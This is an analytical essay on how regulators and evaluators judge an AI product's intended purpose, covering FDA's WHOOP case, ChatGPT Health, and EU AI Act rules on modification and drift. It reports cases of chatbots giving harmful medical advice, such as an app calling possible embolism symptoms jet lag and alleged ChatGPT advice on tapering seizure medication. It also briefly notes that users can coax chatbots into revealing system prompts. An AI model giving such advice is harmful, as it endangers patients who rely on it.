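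In *WHOOP, There It Is*, Karow objected that by FDA's logic, bathroom scales would be medical devices, because weight is inherently associated with diagnosing obesity. This objection is strong against any rule based only on the kind of output, but weaker against FDA's full case. Karow, who advises medical technology companies, also criticised WHOOP for advertising "medical-grade" insights and selling the feature in the same subscription tier as its FDA-cleared ones.

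FDA then changed course in the January 2026 wellness guidance described earlier. Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026) explains that a wellness wearable's outputs still must not prompt or guide specific clinical action. SGB Media's *Whoop Gets a Win for BPI Feature* reproduces the 2026 letter in which FDA told WHOOP that it did not intend to enforce the device rules against the modified feature. WHOOP had changed both the product and its labelling, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of labelling, but FDA now tolerates a feature that still shows users systolic and diastolic numbers.

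The UK regulator, MHRA, states in *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023) that general-purpose models are unlikely to be medical devices if their developers make no medical claims, but models that developers adapt for or direct towards medical purposes are likely to be. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) reaches much the same conclusion about chatbots under the EU's medical device rules.

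Gilbert and colleagues are closer to this position than their slogan suggests, because they also urge developers to state a specific intended purpose and to constrain the model's responses. *Policing the Boundary Between Responsible and Irresponsible Placing on the Market* (Freyer, Wiest and Gilbert, 2025) examined Health Tracker: BP Monitor, an app with an estimated 5 million downloads that included a GPT-4 chatbot called "AI Doctor". The paper concluded that the app is a medical device "because of its claimed medical purpose", which was explicit because the chatbot introduced itself as a cardiologist or an internist.

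The harder case is a general chatbot that gives medical advice although its developer makes no medical claims. A rule that classified systems by their output would probably make every model in the 2026 audit a medical device. Some supporters might welcome that, because they want general chatbots to give only basic, non-medical information. But such a rule would regulate what chatbots can do, and legislators could write it explicitly as a rule about capabilities, for instance by requiring every widely available chatbot to recognise a medical emergency. That seems better than pretending that the developer intended each answer.

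### What a system can do and what it is for

Much of this debate runs together two claims: that outputs show what a system can do, and that they show what it is for.

Outputs are very good evidence of what a system can do. A single ranked list proves that a chatbot can rank applicants. Failure to produce one is weaker evidence that it cannot, because the evaluator may have asked in the wrong way.

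To infer a system's intended use from what it can do, the evaluator must also assume that somebody offers it for those things. With a specialised product, this assumption is often reasonable. WHOOP's feature did little except estimate blood pressure, so FDA could plausibly infer that WHOOP intended people to measure their blood pressure with it. The remaining dispute was whether measuring it was medical. But a language model can suggest a drug, translate a tender and write a birthday poem, so its ability to do any one of them is very little evidence of why the company sells it.

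Martin and Peile argue that the intended use of OpenAI's ChatGPT Health includes symptom-based diagnosis, and that the FDA should intervene. They have more evidence of intended use than they would for an ordinary chatbot, because OpenAI offers a separate product for health. The product's answers may show how well it handles symptoms, but how OpenAI presents the product is better evidence of its intended use.

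Outputs can still show that a declaration is false. If a vendor says that its chatbot refuses to rank applicants and the chatbot ranks them, the statement is false, whatever the vendor intended.

Under the US regulation, a company's knowledge that people use its product for something it neither labels nor advertises may also show intent. An exception covers devices that FDA has authorised or exempted from premarket notification. For these, knowing that health professionals use them in other ways is not enough by itself. As worded, the exception wouldn't protect a general chatbot without that status. But the evidence against the company would be its knowledge of how people use the chatbot, and an evaluator can't get that from test outputs.

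### What goes wrong when an evaluator guesses

An evaluator who guesses the purpose may set the wrong threshold. Suppose one assumes that version B's texts are for filing, and accepts a missing job in 2% of them. A firm with 10,000 applicants a year could then have 200 incomplete texts, which would be a nuisance in a filing system. But if the firm rejects people with career gaps, and half of the missing jobs create a false gap, 100 people a year would be rejected because of an error the evaluator had accepted.

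The evaluator may also test on the wrong population. Flathers and colleagues wrote three versions of each case, in which a clinician described a patient, a caregiver described a relative, or a patient described themselves. When asked an open question about binge-eating disorder, the models recommended lisdexamfetamine in 92% of responses to clinicians, 36% to caregivers and 18% to patients. Across all cases, the models advised consulting a professional in 66% of responses to clinicians and 95% of responses to the other two groups.

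The versions also differed in style, and the clinician's version named the diagnosis, so the asker's role may not explain the whole difference. Whatever the cause, an evaluator who mistakes a patient chatbot for a doctor's tool and tests it in clinical shorthand will learn little about the answers patients get.

Even correct advice may suit only some users. In the experiment by Weissman and colleagues, some of the emergency advice, such as giving intravenous antibiotics, was suitable only for trained clinicians. Other advice, such as giving naloxone for an opioid overdose, was also suitable for bystanders. An evaluator who doesn't know who will read the answers can't tell whether they are safe to follow.

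Evaluators can easily miss harms when they assume a system's intended use is less risky than it is. In one test of the AI Doctor, Freyer and colleagues described shortness of breath, chest pain, nausea and anxiety after a long flight. The app suggested jet lag and recommended rest, fluids and light exercise. An evaluator who took it for a wellness app might have found this advice sensible, but the physicians who assessed it considered it dangerous because the symptoms could mean a blood clot in the lungs and the user needed immediate medical attention.

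Similarly, someone who assumes that a wristband is for athletes may check whether its readings follow training and sleep, but never check what happens if it gives a falsely low reading to a person with hypertension, who could then put off treatment. The FDA raised this risk with WHOOP.

The opposite mistake produces false alarms. The models that so often recommended deep brain stimulation for OCD had been asked whether there were any procedures to recommend. Of the 408 responses that mentioned it, 382 reserved it for cases that other treatments hadn't helped, which is a reasonable answer from a tool that explains the available options. The same models gave it an average rating of −1.8 as an initial treatment, on a scale from −3 to +3, so an evaluator who assumed that they were choosing a patient's first treatment would report a serious failure.

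If the intended use is unknown, the evaluator can test for the two or three most plausible uses and say which use each result assumes, for example "adequate for filing, not adequate for rejecting applicants". This takes more work, and some of the results will be irrelevant, but a customer who knows what the tool is for can pick the result that applies.

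## How to check a declared purpose against other evidence

An evaluator who can't work out a system's purpose from its outputs will usually start with the provider's description. But a provider can gain by describing its system as narrower or less harmful than the product it sells, so the evaluator should compare the description with other evidence.

The company selling version B, the CV summariser, avoids the high-risk duties if the tool merely helps recruiters navigate a CV. Medical companies have a similar incentive. MedTech Dive quotes Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, as saying that most generative AI tools are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", for example by doing administrative work. Much of this is legitimate. A company that builds a scheduling tool to avoid making a medical device has followed the law, unlike one that builds a diagnostic tool and calls it a scheduling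 tool.

Wellness apps and medical devices can be hard to tell apart in a large market. According to FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), a paper for an advisory committee, tens of thousands of apps offer to monitor or support mental health. Companies sell most of them as wellness apps, without FDA review. FDA had authorised fewer than twenty digital mental health devices, none of which used AI, and it noted that users may not know the difference between these and wellness apps. These figures don't show how many apps are misleadingly described, since a mood diary or a breathing timer probably needs no review.

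A description can be misleading without being dishonest. Lawyers write the terms of service to limit liability, marketing staff write the website to attract customers, and engineers write the model's instructions to make the product useful. In 2025 WHOOP advertised its blood-pressure feature as an example of "medical-grade" insights while telling the FDA that the feature was not a medical device. The two descriptions may have come from different people who each believed what they wrote.

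### A checking procedure

Suppose an evaluator wants to check the rewritten statement for version B, which promises a plain list of jobs, qualifications and languages and forbids ranking. The check could have five steps:

1. **Collect the evidence.** This includes the statement, the advertising, the contracts, the system prompt (the standing instructions that the company gives the model), the connected tools and the usage logs. The evaluator should note the date and product version of each, because an old brochure may describe something the company no longer sells.
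2. **List the uses that each source implies.** Each entry should specify who does what with the output. Ideally, somebody who hasn't read the statement does this for the other sources, since a reader who knows the official purpose will tend to find it everywhere.
3. **Mark the conflicts.** A source that doesn't mention a use is different from one that contradicts the statement.
4. **Ask the provider.** "Is this tool for ranking applicants?" invites a simple no. It is better to quote the conflicting material and ask what the company will change.
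5. **Record what stays unresolved.** The record should include both readings, the evidence for each, and the risk tier and tests that would follow.

The results for version B might look like this:

| Source | What the evaluator finds | Use it implies | Conflict with the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | A customer story titled "From 400 applicants to 20 by lunchtime" | Shortlisting | Yes |
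| Contract | One customer bought "pre-selection support" | Shortlisting | Yes, for that customer |
| System prompt | "Put the jobs most relevant to the vacancy first" | Comparing applicants with the vacancy | Yes |
| Connected tools | Export to a spreadsheet | Almost anything | No, but it makes sorting easier |
| Usage logs | Half of all rejections come within five seconds of opening the CV | Deciding from the text alone | Not with the wording, but probably with its aim |

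The company might withdraw the customer story, correct the contract and delete the line from the system prompt. These are improvements, but customers who bought the tool to shortlist people may well keep doing so. Deleting the line also changes the product, so the company has to repeat any tests it ran with the old prompt.

The quick rejections are harder to explain, because recruiters may be relying on the text or spotting something obvious in the CV, such as a missing licence. The evaluator could ask the company to record how far recruiters scroll. Until that data is available, the evaluator should mark the question as unresolved and report whether the tool is accurate enough for each use.

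When a disclaimer conflicts with a signed contract, the contract is usually the better guide to what the company is selling. A disclaimer is easy to add and may save the company an expensive assessment, whereas promising pre-selection support in a contract exposes it to regulation, and to a complaint if the product doesn't deliver.

### What each source can show

| Source | Good evidence of | Poor evidence of | Whether an outsider can get it |
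|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of purpose | The uses for which the provider accepts responsibility | What customers do | Usually, but not the technical documentation |
| Advertising | The uses the provider promotes | Whether the product is any good at them | Yes, apart from sales calls and private demonstrations |
| Contracts | What the provider promised one customer | What it offers everyone else | Standard terms only |
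| System prompt | What the provider wants the model to do and refuse | Whether the model complies | Rarely |
| Connected tools | What the product can read or change | Whether anyone uses the connection | Partly, from public lists of integrations |
| Usage logs | What people ask for | What the provider wanted, and what people do with the answer | Almost never |

Outside evaluators usually lack the system prompt and the logs, the two sources closest to the working product. A user can sometimes persuade a chatbot to reveal its prompt, but can't be sure the text is complete or current. Providers have good privacy reasons to withhold conversations. They could share totals instead, but those depend on how the provider sorted the conversations into categories.

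As a compromise, an independent person could label a random sample of conversations under a confidentiality agreement. With 400 conversations, the evaluator could estimate the share of any use to within about 5 percentage points. That is precise enough for common uses, but the sample may miss rare ones. If none of the 400 involved ranking applicants, the true share could still be around 0.75%, or 7,500 conversations a month for a product that handles a million.

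An outsider can still learn a lot without the logs. FDA based its case against WHOOP mainly on two public sources, the company's website and an article about the feature, and on the company's private answers to the agency's questions.

### Objective intent in US law

US device law already calls for regulators to compare a declared purpose with other evidence. Under section 801.4 of FDA's regulations (reproduced in eCFR), FDA infers "objective intent" from outward evidence, such as advertising and design, and doesn't have to prove what executives privately wanted.

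A product's design can be evidence of its intended use even if the company says little. Sidley's *Five Ways FDA's New Final Rule on Intended Use* (2021) quotes FDA's explanation that a product's characteristics can help determine whether its maker intends it to affect the body. Design is good evidence for a pacemaker, which suits hardly any other use. For a general language model, the parts a company adds for one purpose, such as a connection to medical records, are more informative than the model's abilities.

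The most disputed provision lets FDA treat a company's knowledge of an unadvertised use as evidence of intent. FDA Law Blog's *The 6-Year Saga Finally Ends* (2021) recounts that FDA first proposed to delete this provision, then kept it in a 2017 rule. The resulting outcry led the agency to propose another version in 2020.

Companies had reason to object to treating a use as intended just because the maker knew about it. Doctors often use devices in ways that FDA hasn't reviewed, and the maker may hear about it from its own sales staff. Under that standard, a company could have to seek authorisation for a new intended use because of its customers' choices.

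The 2021 rule kept the provision but added the exception described earlier, for authorised or exempt devices that health professionals use in other ways. The exception applies only when FDA relies "solely" on the company's knowledge of that use. If the maker of a cleared chest X-ray detector learns that some hospitals use it on children, that knowledge alone doesn't make children's X-rays an intended use. But if the maker then sends sales staff to children's hospitals, FDA can consider the knowledge and the sales campaign together.

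The exception doesn't protect general chatbots, so FDA may count the developer's knowledge as evidence of intended use, but it doesn't have to. The regulation doesn't specify how much knowledge is enough.

### WHOOP's blood-pressure feature

WHOOP met with FDA twice in May 2025 and followed up with a letter on 2 June. The company argued that its daily blood-pressure estimate was not for diagnosing or treating disease, and that it fell under the exemption for software that encourages a healthy lifestyle. FDA disagreed and sent a warning letter in July.

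The letter's most persuasive argument is probably its comparison with other products, because it doesn't require guessing what WHOOP privately wanted. FDA had already cleared blood-pressure monitors whose labels never mentioned diagnosing hypertension. WHOOP's feature also measured blood pressure, although it gave a daily range and midpoint instead of a live reading.

The evidence from actual use is weaker. FDA didn't say how many people were using the feature to monitor their hypertension, and even a large number would show only that users ignored the disclaimers. That would be a good reason to worry about harm, but weak evidence that WHOOP wanted those customers.

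In its public reply, reported by SGB Media, WHOOP compared its blood pressure feature to tracking breathing rate and said the feature was "not to diagnose or treat any condition". It also described checking the estimates against clinical readings. Such checks matter for safety, but an accurate estimate can be used for either general tracking or diagnosis. Bloomberg Law's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025) reports that the company declined to disable the feature.

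FDA relaxed its policy on such estimates in its January 2026 wellness guidance, but kept some limits. Innolitics' *2026 Clinical Decision Support and General Wellness Guidance Updates* (2026) lists what can still disqualify a product, whether it appears in the advertising or in the product itself:

- references to diseases
- diagnostic thresholds
- alerts that prompt clinical action
- "medical grade" claims
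- claims to substitute for a medical device

An evaluator can use this as a checklist. Innolitics concluded at the time that the FDA was still taking a strict position on WHOOP and had excluded WHOOP's feature from the new policy.

Five months later, FDA's *Closeout Letter* (2026), dated 17 June, ended the case. It doesn't describe WHOOP's changes to the product and its labelling, so it is unclear how much the company had conceded to FDA.

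FDA also didn't accept WHOOP's argument that the feature isn't a device. Under the guidance, the agency doesn't intend to examine whether low-risk wellness products are devices, so the original dispute remains unresolved. The letter covers only WHOOP's modified feature, so a competitor that copied the original gauge and the "medical-grade" slogan couldn't rely on it.

### What OpenAI says ChatGPT Health is for

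OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) announced a separate space in ChatGPT where people could connect their medical records and fitness apps. It stated that Health "is not intended for diagnosis or treatment" and supports medical care without replacing it. Its listed uses included understanding test results, preparing for a doctor's appointment, getting advice on diet and exercise, and comparing insurance options.

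The public material contains several tensions but no flat contradictions. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), which announced the wider US release on 23 July, doesn't include January's sentence about diagnosis. It says only that ChatGPT doesn't replace the care and judgement of medical professionals. But OpenAI executives repeated the earlier limit to reporters, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. The omission is worth asking about, but it is weak evidence that the purpose had changed.

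The January announcement also showed an opening screen that asked users how they were feeling. The question could be a polite greeting or an invitation to describe symptoms. An evaluator could ask OpenAI which answers it expected and how it wanted the model to respond.

OpenAI's safety tests should not be treated as proof of a diagnostic purpose. Ashley Alexander, its vice-president for health products, told reporters that the latest models correctly recommended emergency care more than 99% of the time when someone needed it, and avoided unnecessary recommendations equally often. A model must assess symptoms in some way to do this. But people will describe emergencies to a chatbot regardless of its terms of use, and a responsible provider should prepare for that. Treating the tests as proof would also discourage companies from running them.

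### Whether ChatGPT Health is legally a device

The case for treating it as one appears in Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, by Quincy Martin, a student fellow at the Harvard centre, and Alex Peile, a law student. They argue as follows:

1. One function intended for diagnosis or prevention is enough to bring a product under FDA's authority, even if its other functions only support a healthy lifestyle.
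2. FDA can look beyond a company's disclaimers to the product's design and to its customers' known behaviour.
3. People will predictably ask about a cough or a blemish to save the time and cost of seeing a doctor.
4. If OpenAI doesn't prevent this, the lack of guardrails is an intentional part of the design.
5. The intended use therefore includes diagnosis from symptoms.

The second step is sound, as the WHOOP case shows. The fourth is the weakest, because the essay notes only that the product's advertisements mention no safeguards against such misuse. It doesn't report a test of whether the product has any. Safeguards could also be missing for other reasons, such as neglect or a fear of blocking harmless questions. FDA would need more evidence to show that OpenAI wanted people to diagnose themselves.

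A better argument starts with the tasks that OpenAI advertises. According to Innolitics, software that gives patients recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment meets the definition of a device, and the exemption for decision support covers only tools for health professionals. ChatGPT Health can compare a new test result with earlier ones. Telling a user that their cholesterol has risen since March looks like information, but adding that the rise is probably due to a new medicine and that they should ask about changing it looks more like a recommendation. OpenAI's product description doesn't clearly separate the two.

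There is also a reasonable case for accepting OpenAI's stated limits. The legal definition depends on intended use, and most of the advertised tasks help people understand information or talk to a doctor. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA: Nonmedical wearable health data won't face oversight* quotes Marty Makary, then FDA commissioner, as saying in January that software "simply providing information" could operate without FDA regulation. If every foreseeable question counted as an intended use, a search engine might also be classified as a medical device.

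*The FDA's Hands-Off Approach to Medical AI Is a Win* (2026), an opinion piece in the libertarian magazine Reason, adds that consumers want this kind of access and can already upload test results to ChatGPT. This is a fair argument about whether strict regulation would help anyone, but not evidence of what the product is for.

On the public evidence, OpenAI's limits seem credible when the product explains a document or prepares questions for a doctor. They are less convincing when it uses someone's own records to suggest what to do. The system prompt and a sample of conversations would help show whether OpenAI designs the product to answer "What do I have?" or to redirect the question.

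The same description may lead to a different result in another jurisdiction. Pye (2026), in *ChatGPT Health likely to be regulated as 'medical device' in the UK*, reported that OpenAI wouldn't offer ChatGPT Health in the UK or the EU until it had worked through additional compliance measures. The January announcement had already excluded the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK.

### Action since May 2026

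FDA had apparently taken no public action against ChatGPT Health by early December. In September, MedTech Dive reported that commercial chatbots were still outside the agency's remit. It also quoted Luis Gil Abinader of the nonprofit Generation Patient, who wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health. Such a rule would avoid the dispute over intended use but would cover many more products.

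Private plaintiffs have been more active. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches Health in ChatGPT a day after lawsuit* (2026) describes a lawsuit that Scott Winters filed on 22 July. Winters alleges that GPT-4o dismissed his dizziness and blood-pressure swings, and that he delayed treatment for about six weeks before a near-fatal pulmonary embolism in July 2025. He wants the court to halt Health in ChatGPT until independent auditors verify that it is safe.

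Two more suits followed. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026) describes one over advice on mental health treatment. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* covers the other, in which the parents of a woman who died allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medication.

These are allegations, and the courts may never rule on whether ChatGPT Health is a device. Winters' claims include negligence, strict liability and practising medicine without a licence. The events he describes also took place before ChatGPT Health existed. The lawsuits could still help evaluators, because a court can order a company to produce internal messages, system prompts and logs that outsiders would not otherwise see.

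### How many people ask chatbots about health

OpenAI reports the largest figures. In January 2026 it said over 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness, and in July it put the figure at more than 300 million. Smithsonian Magazine's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Health Can Understand Users' Medical Data* cites an OpenAI report that more than 40 million people ask health questions each day and over 5% of all messages to ChatGPT are about health care.

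The daily and weekly figures suggest that most people ask only occasionally. If 40 million people ask each day and 230 million ask each week, the average weekly user asks on about 1.2 days a week. The estimate is rough because OpenAI gives both figures as minimums and may have counted them differently.

In its January announcement, OpenAI attributes the weekly figure to a "de-identified analysis of conversations" but doesn't explain how it decided which ones were about health. A request for a low-salt recipe and a description of chest pain might both count. The figures show that health is a very common topic, but not how often people ask for a diagnosis. OpenAI also chose the categories and which results to publish, so an independent study of a random sample would be more useful to an evaluator.

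MedTech Dive mentions a survey in *JMIR Mental Health* in which nearly a quarter of language model users reported using one for mental health. This share of people can't be compared directly with OpenAI's figure of 5% of messages, because many people could use a chatbot for mental health while sending very few messages about it.

OpenAI seems to have described one result in two ways. According to its July announcement, among people with access to the separate Health space, more than 70% of health-related *conversations* took place outside it. At the press briefing, a member of the health team said that more than 70% of *users* were still having such conversations in the main chat. An evaluator should ask for the underlying counts before relying on either version.

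### Why frequent use doesn't settle intent

Frequent use is strong evidence that a use is foreseeable. A company that reports hundreds of millions of health questions a week should expect some users to describe their symptoms and ask what is wrong. An evaluator should test how the product responds to such questions, whether or not the company intended that use.

But frequent requests for a diagnosis are much weaker evidence of intent, because people ask a popular chatbot about all kinds of things. Suppose that 90% of companies that intend their chatbot for diagnosis would see many such requests, and that 80% of companies that don't intend it for diagnosis would too. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.80 = 1.125, so an evaluator who started with a 30% chance that the company intended diagnosis should raise it only to about 33%.

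The company's response to the requests can be more informative than the requests themselves. If 60% of companies that intended diagnosis would add a feature to make it easier, and only 20% of the others would, the likelihood ratio is 3. With the same 30% starting point, adding the feature raises the chance that the company intended diagnosis to 56%. These numbers are invented, and a real evaluator would have to defend theirs, but a deliberate change to the product will usually be better evidence of intent than how the public uses it.

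When OpenAI found that most health conversations took place outside the Health space, it let users draw on their connected records throughout ChatGPT. This is strong evidence that OpenAI intends to offer personal health information in ordinary conversations, as it openly says, but much weaker evidence that it intends to diagnose, since the company's examples include choosing a restaurant that suits a dietary restriction and planning gentle weekend activities after an injury.

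Foreseeable use has different legal effects in the EU and the US, so an evaluator should record how common a use is separately from any conclusion about whether the provider intended it.

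## What happens when the use changes after release

The provider's declared purpose, risk classification and test results from before the first sale can all go out of date. The provider may start offering the system for another purpose or change the system itself. A customer may put it to another use, or users may gradually start using it differently while the software and its documents stay the same.

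| Event | Example | Legal result under the AI Act | Testing result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider changes the stated purpose | A new brochure offers version B for shortlisting | The provider has to classify the system again. If it was already high-risk, it normally needs a new conformity assessment | New tests for the new purpose, although the software is the same |
| The provider changes the system | A newer language model replaces the old one | A high-risk system needs a new assessment if the change is substantial. An exempt one may lose its exemption | Repeat every test that the change could affect |
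| A customer repurposes the system | An employer decides to reject applicants by version B's texts | The customer takes on the provider's duties if the new use is high-risk | The customer has to test for the new use |
| Users drift | Recruiters gradually stop reading the CVs | Unclear, because nobody decided anything | The old results describe a way of working that is disappearing |

The legal results assume that the high-risk duties already apply, which for hiring tools means from December 2027.

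### What counts as a substantial modification

The AI Act treats a high-risk system as new after a *substantial modification*, so the system needs another conformity assessment. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the initial assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or modify the intended purpose that the provider assessed.

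Recital 128, which Ferrario quotes, is looser than the article because it covers any change that *may* affect compliance, such as a change of operating system. An upgrade that turns out to be harmless would count under the recital but not clearly under the article. The article is the binding text, but the provider still has to test the upgrade to know that it was harmless.

Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, works through a case close to version C. A retailer buys a tool whose vendor assessed it for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's HR department then uses it to choose employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. Schnurr considers this a likely substantial modification. Smaller changes to the same tool are harder to judge:

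- The retailer uses it for all its vacancies, including management. The assessment covered only entry-level jobs, so the context of use has changed. But both kinds of job fall under the same entry in Annex III, and nobody has said how far a purpose can grow within one entry.
- HR retrains it on the past year's applications. This looks like maintenance, unless the results shift for some groups of applicants.
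- HR changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using settings that the vendor provides. The vendor evidently foresaw adjustments, but that argument is only good for the range of settings it tested.
- The vendor replaces the underlying model, and accuracy changes significantly. This is the strongest candidate of the four unless the vendor planned for it.

A provider who describes more changes in the initial assessment will face fewer substantial modifications later. Schnurr calls this a strategic choice, because it determines who bears the cost of re-assessment.

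According to the Commission's *Blue Guide* to EU product rules, which Schnurr draws on, a new assessment needn't repeat tests on aspects that the modification doesn't affect. This avoids a lot of retesting when somebody adds a video feature to a ranking tool, but much less when the vendor replaces the language model, since the new model could write or rank anything differently.

Schnurr wants routine updates to stay outside the rule so that providers aren't afraid to improve their products. (His paper belongs to a series that Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported.) But he also suggests checking periodically whether many small updates add up to a substantial one. Suppose 99.5% of a CV tool's texts contain every job, and each monthly update lowers that share by 0.1 percentage points. No ordinary test would detect a single update's effect, but after a year the share would be 98.3%. Testing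 each update against the original threshold as well as last month's version would make this decline much easier to catch.

### Changes approved in advance

US device law lets a company get some changes authorised before it makes them. Congress added this option, called a *predetermined change control plan*, in December 2022. The plan describes the changes the company expects to make, how it will test each one, what result it will accept, and what risks the changes bring. If FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the company can make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan.

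UpDoc's plan for its insulin app, described earlier, allows new languages but no change to how the app calculates a dose. A new language suits this procedure because the task stays the same. The company can decide today that the app must record spoken glucose readings correctly in Spanish, and test for that next year.

A change of intended use generally can't go into such a plan. For UpDoc, a new intended use would remove the basis for comparing the app with the older insulin calculator. It would also change what counts as success. If UpDoc's maker wanted the app to diagnose diabetes, testing whether it records glucose readings correctly would provide very little evidence about whether its diagnoses were right.

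The nearest EU equivalent is Article 43(4) of the AI Act, which covers high-risk systems that keep learning after release. Changes that the provider determined in advance, assessed and documented don't count as substantial modifications.

Advance approval covers one product, but other products may depend on its output. In another of Schnurr's cases, a hospital uses one system to estimate patients' risk before surgery and a second, from a different vendor, to raise an alarm if they deteriorate afterwards. The alarm is more sensitive for patients whom the first system rated high-risk. The first vendor recalibrates its system under a change control plan, making it more accurate for elderly patients. This slightly changes what the ratings mean, so the alarm may perform worse even though the alarm itself has not changed. Neither system has necessarily undergone a substantial modification, but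 the hospital can no longer rely on the alarm's old test results. A good plan would name the systems that receive the output and require the vendor to warn whoever runs them.

### When a customer becomes the provider

Under the amended text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a company other than the original provider takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system that remains high-risk, or changes the intended purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. A customer who uses version C for promotions would probably fall under the rule on substantial modification, while one who rejects applicants based on version B's texts would fall under the rule on changed purpose.

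The wording about changed purpose is slightly odd because the provider's materials determine the intended purpose, so a customer can't literally modify it by using the product differently. The rule only works if the customer's decision counts as a new purpose. That is easier to accept when managers write a hiring policy around the tool than when two recruiters develop a shortcut.

Once Article 25 applies, the original provider is no longer the provider of "that specific AI system", though it remains the provider for its other customers. It must cooperate with the new provider, which since the 2026 amendment includes supplying sufficient technical documentation, explaining known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing. The explanation of failure modes may be the most useful of these to a customer who has never seen the model.

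A provider escapes these duties by clearly ruling out changes that would make its system high-risk. Version B's statement forbids sorting and filtering applicants, which arguably does this, but the company would be safer if it added a sentence in the Act's own terms. Schnurr points out that the Act doesn't specify where such a restriction must appear or whether technical safeguards must support it. It is also unclear whether the restriction releases the company from Article 25(4), which requires suppliers of components for high-risk systems to agree in writing what help they will give.

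The Act doesn't seem to require the customer to tell the original provider about the change, either, so they could have duties to each other without the original provider knowing.

Article 96 of the AI Act requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on both Article 25 and substantial modification (*Article 96*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). The Commission's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists both as planned, but neither seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

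### Noticing drift

When users gradually change how they use a system, there may be no decision to which Article 25 can apply. Schnurr describes a company that gives all its staff a general-purpose assistant. HR employees still rank applicants themselves, but they use the assistant to summarise CVs, and some ask it for systematic comparisons. He considers it unclear whether this makes the company a provider, and warns that a low threshold would turn very many customers into providers. A sensible threshold might be whether management adopted the practice, or knew of it and let it continue. The guidelines could adopt a similar test, but the Act itself doesn't contain one.

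To detect this kind of drift, the company has to monitor how the system is used, including who logs in, how long they take to decide, and which other software receives the texts. Monitoring accuracy will not reveal the drift, because Version B's texts stay just as accurate when recruiters stop reading the CVs.

The Act's duty to monitor a system after release applies only to high-risk systems, so the provider of an exempt tool may have no legal reason to check whether its use has changed. Monitoring under the Act is therefore least likely to detect drift from an exempt use into a high-risk one.

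The rules for related cases help only a little. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that, according to the EU AI Office, developers of general-purpose models can analyse usage as part of their monitoring. That advice concerns systemic risks, so a developer could follow it without ever counting rejected job applicants. Certain deployers of high-risk systems will have to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they start using them, and update the assessment if relevant elements change during use. Uuk reports that the Commission is taking comments on a template for this assessment until 15 January 2027.

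An AI agent's behaviour can change after release, as can the way people use it, because the agent may accumulate memory and adjust to feedback without an update. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. They advise providers to begin with an inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. Repeating the inventory every few months would take little effort and could also reveal changes in use. For version B, it might reveal a new connection to the software that sends rejection emails.

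### Whether an updated system is still the same system

The rule on substantial modification rests on a question that philosophers have long asked about ships and other objects, namely how much a thing can change and still be the same thing. Ferrario answers it for AI by adapting an account by the philosophers Carrara and Vermaas. On this account, a technical object's identity depends on its function and the standards it has to meet in its setting, more than on its parts. Ferrario gives an AI system three identifying features:

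- its *techno-function*, which is what its designers built it to do
- its *trustworthiness profile*, a documented set of requirements for working properly, such as accuracy, fairness and explainability
- its *trustworthiness level*, a combined measure of how well it meets those requirements at a given time.

A system today is the same one as last year's only if all three match.

Ferrario's main case is a system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. A respiratory disease spreads, mostly among older people, and the patients no longer resemble those in the original data. Over about a month, the provider retrains the system on new hospital data, adding fairness constraints to reduce differences between age groups and explanations of the form "this patient would have been high priority if...". The hospital's own engineers make further changes that the provider doesn't oversee.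 Doctors eventually notice that different patients get essentially the same explanation. The provider, which has licensed the system to twelve institutions, insists that it is still the same system.

On Ferrario's account, this is probably not the same system. Its function is still triage, but the fairness constraints and explanations changed its profile, and the retraining suggests that its level had dropped. It would be the same system only if the provider had planned these changes and the combined level remained high enough despite the loss of accuracy.

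The Act would probably lead to the same result for different reasons. The intended purpose hasn't changed, but useless explanations could affect compliance with the rules on transparency and human oversight. Applying the Act also requires establishing who made the substantial change. If the hospital's engineers did, the hospital may have become the provider of its own copy under Article 25, while the other eleven institutions still use the vendor's product. Test results from those eleven would then be poor evidence about the hospital's copy.

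One weakness of the account is that the combined level can hide a sharp decline in one property. Suppose the profile had included explanations from the start, and the provider weights accuracy at 50%, fairness at 30% and explanations at 20%. Scores of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.90 give a level of 0.87. If an update changes them to 0.92, 0.95 and 0.50, the level is still about 0.85, although the explanations are much worse. Ferrario proposes broad bands so that small fluctuations don't trigger a re-assessment, and both levels could easily fall into the same band. The Act doesn't allow gains on one requirement to offset a failure on another, because a high-risk system has to meet each one. Ferrario does want providers to declare and justify their weights, which would at least make the trade-off visible.

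Taken literally, the account also counts a system as new when it improves enough to enter a higher band. Improvement is a strange reason to require a costly assessment, though it is reasonable to check a large improvement for side effects.

Ferrario's recommendation that providers report purpose in testable form is more useful than the combined score. The record would include the people the system is for, limits on where customers can use it, excluded uses, and assumptions about its setting, such as who oversees it. Anyone could then compare an updated system or a new use with the record line by line. Ferrario hasn't tested whether this makes decisions more consistent, and acknowledges that nobody can anticipate every change to a high-risk system.

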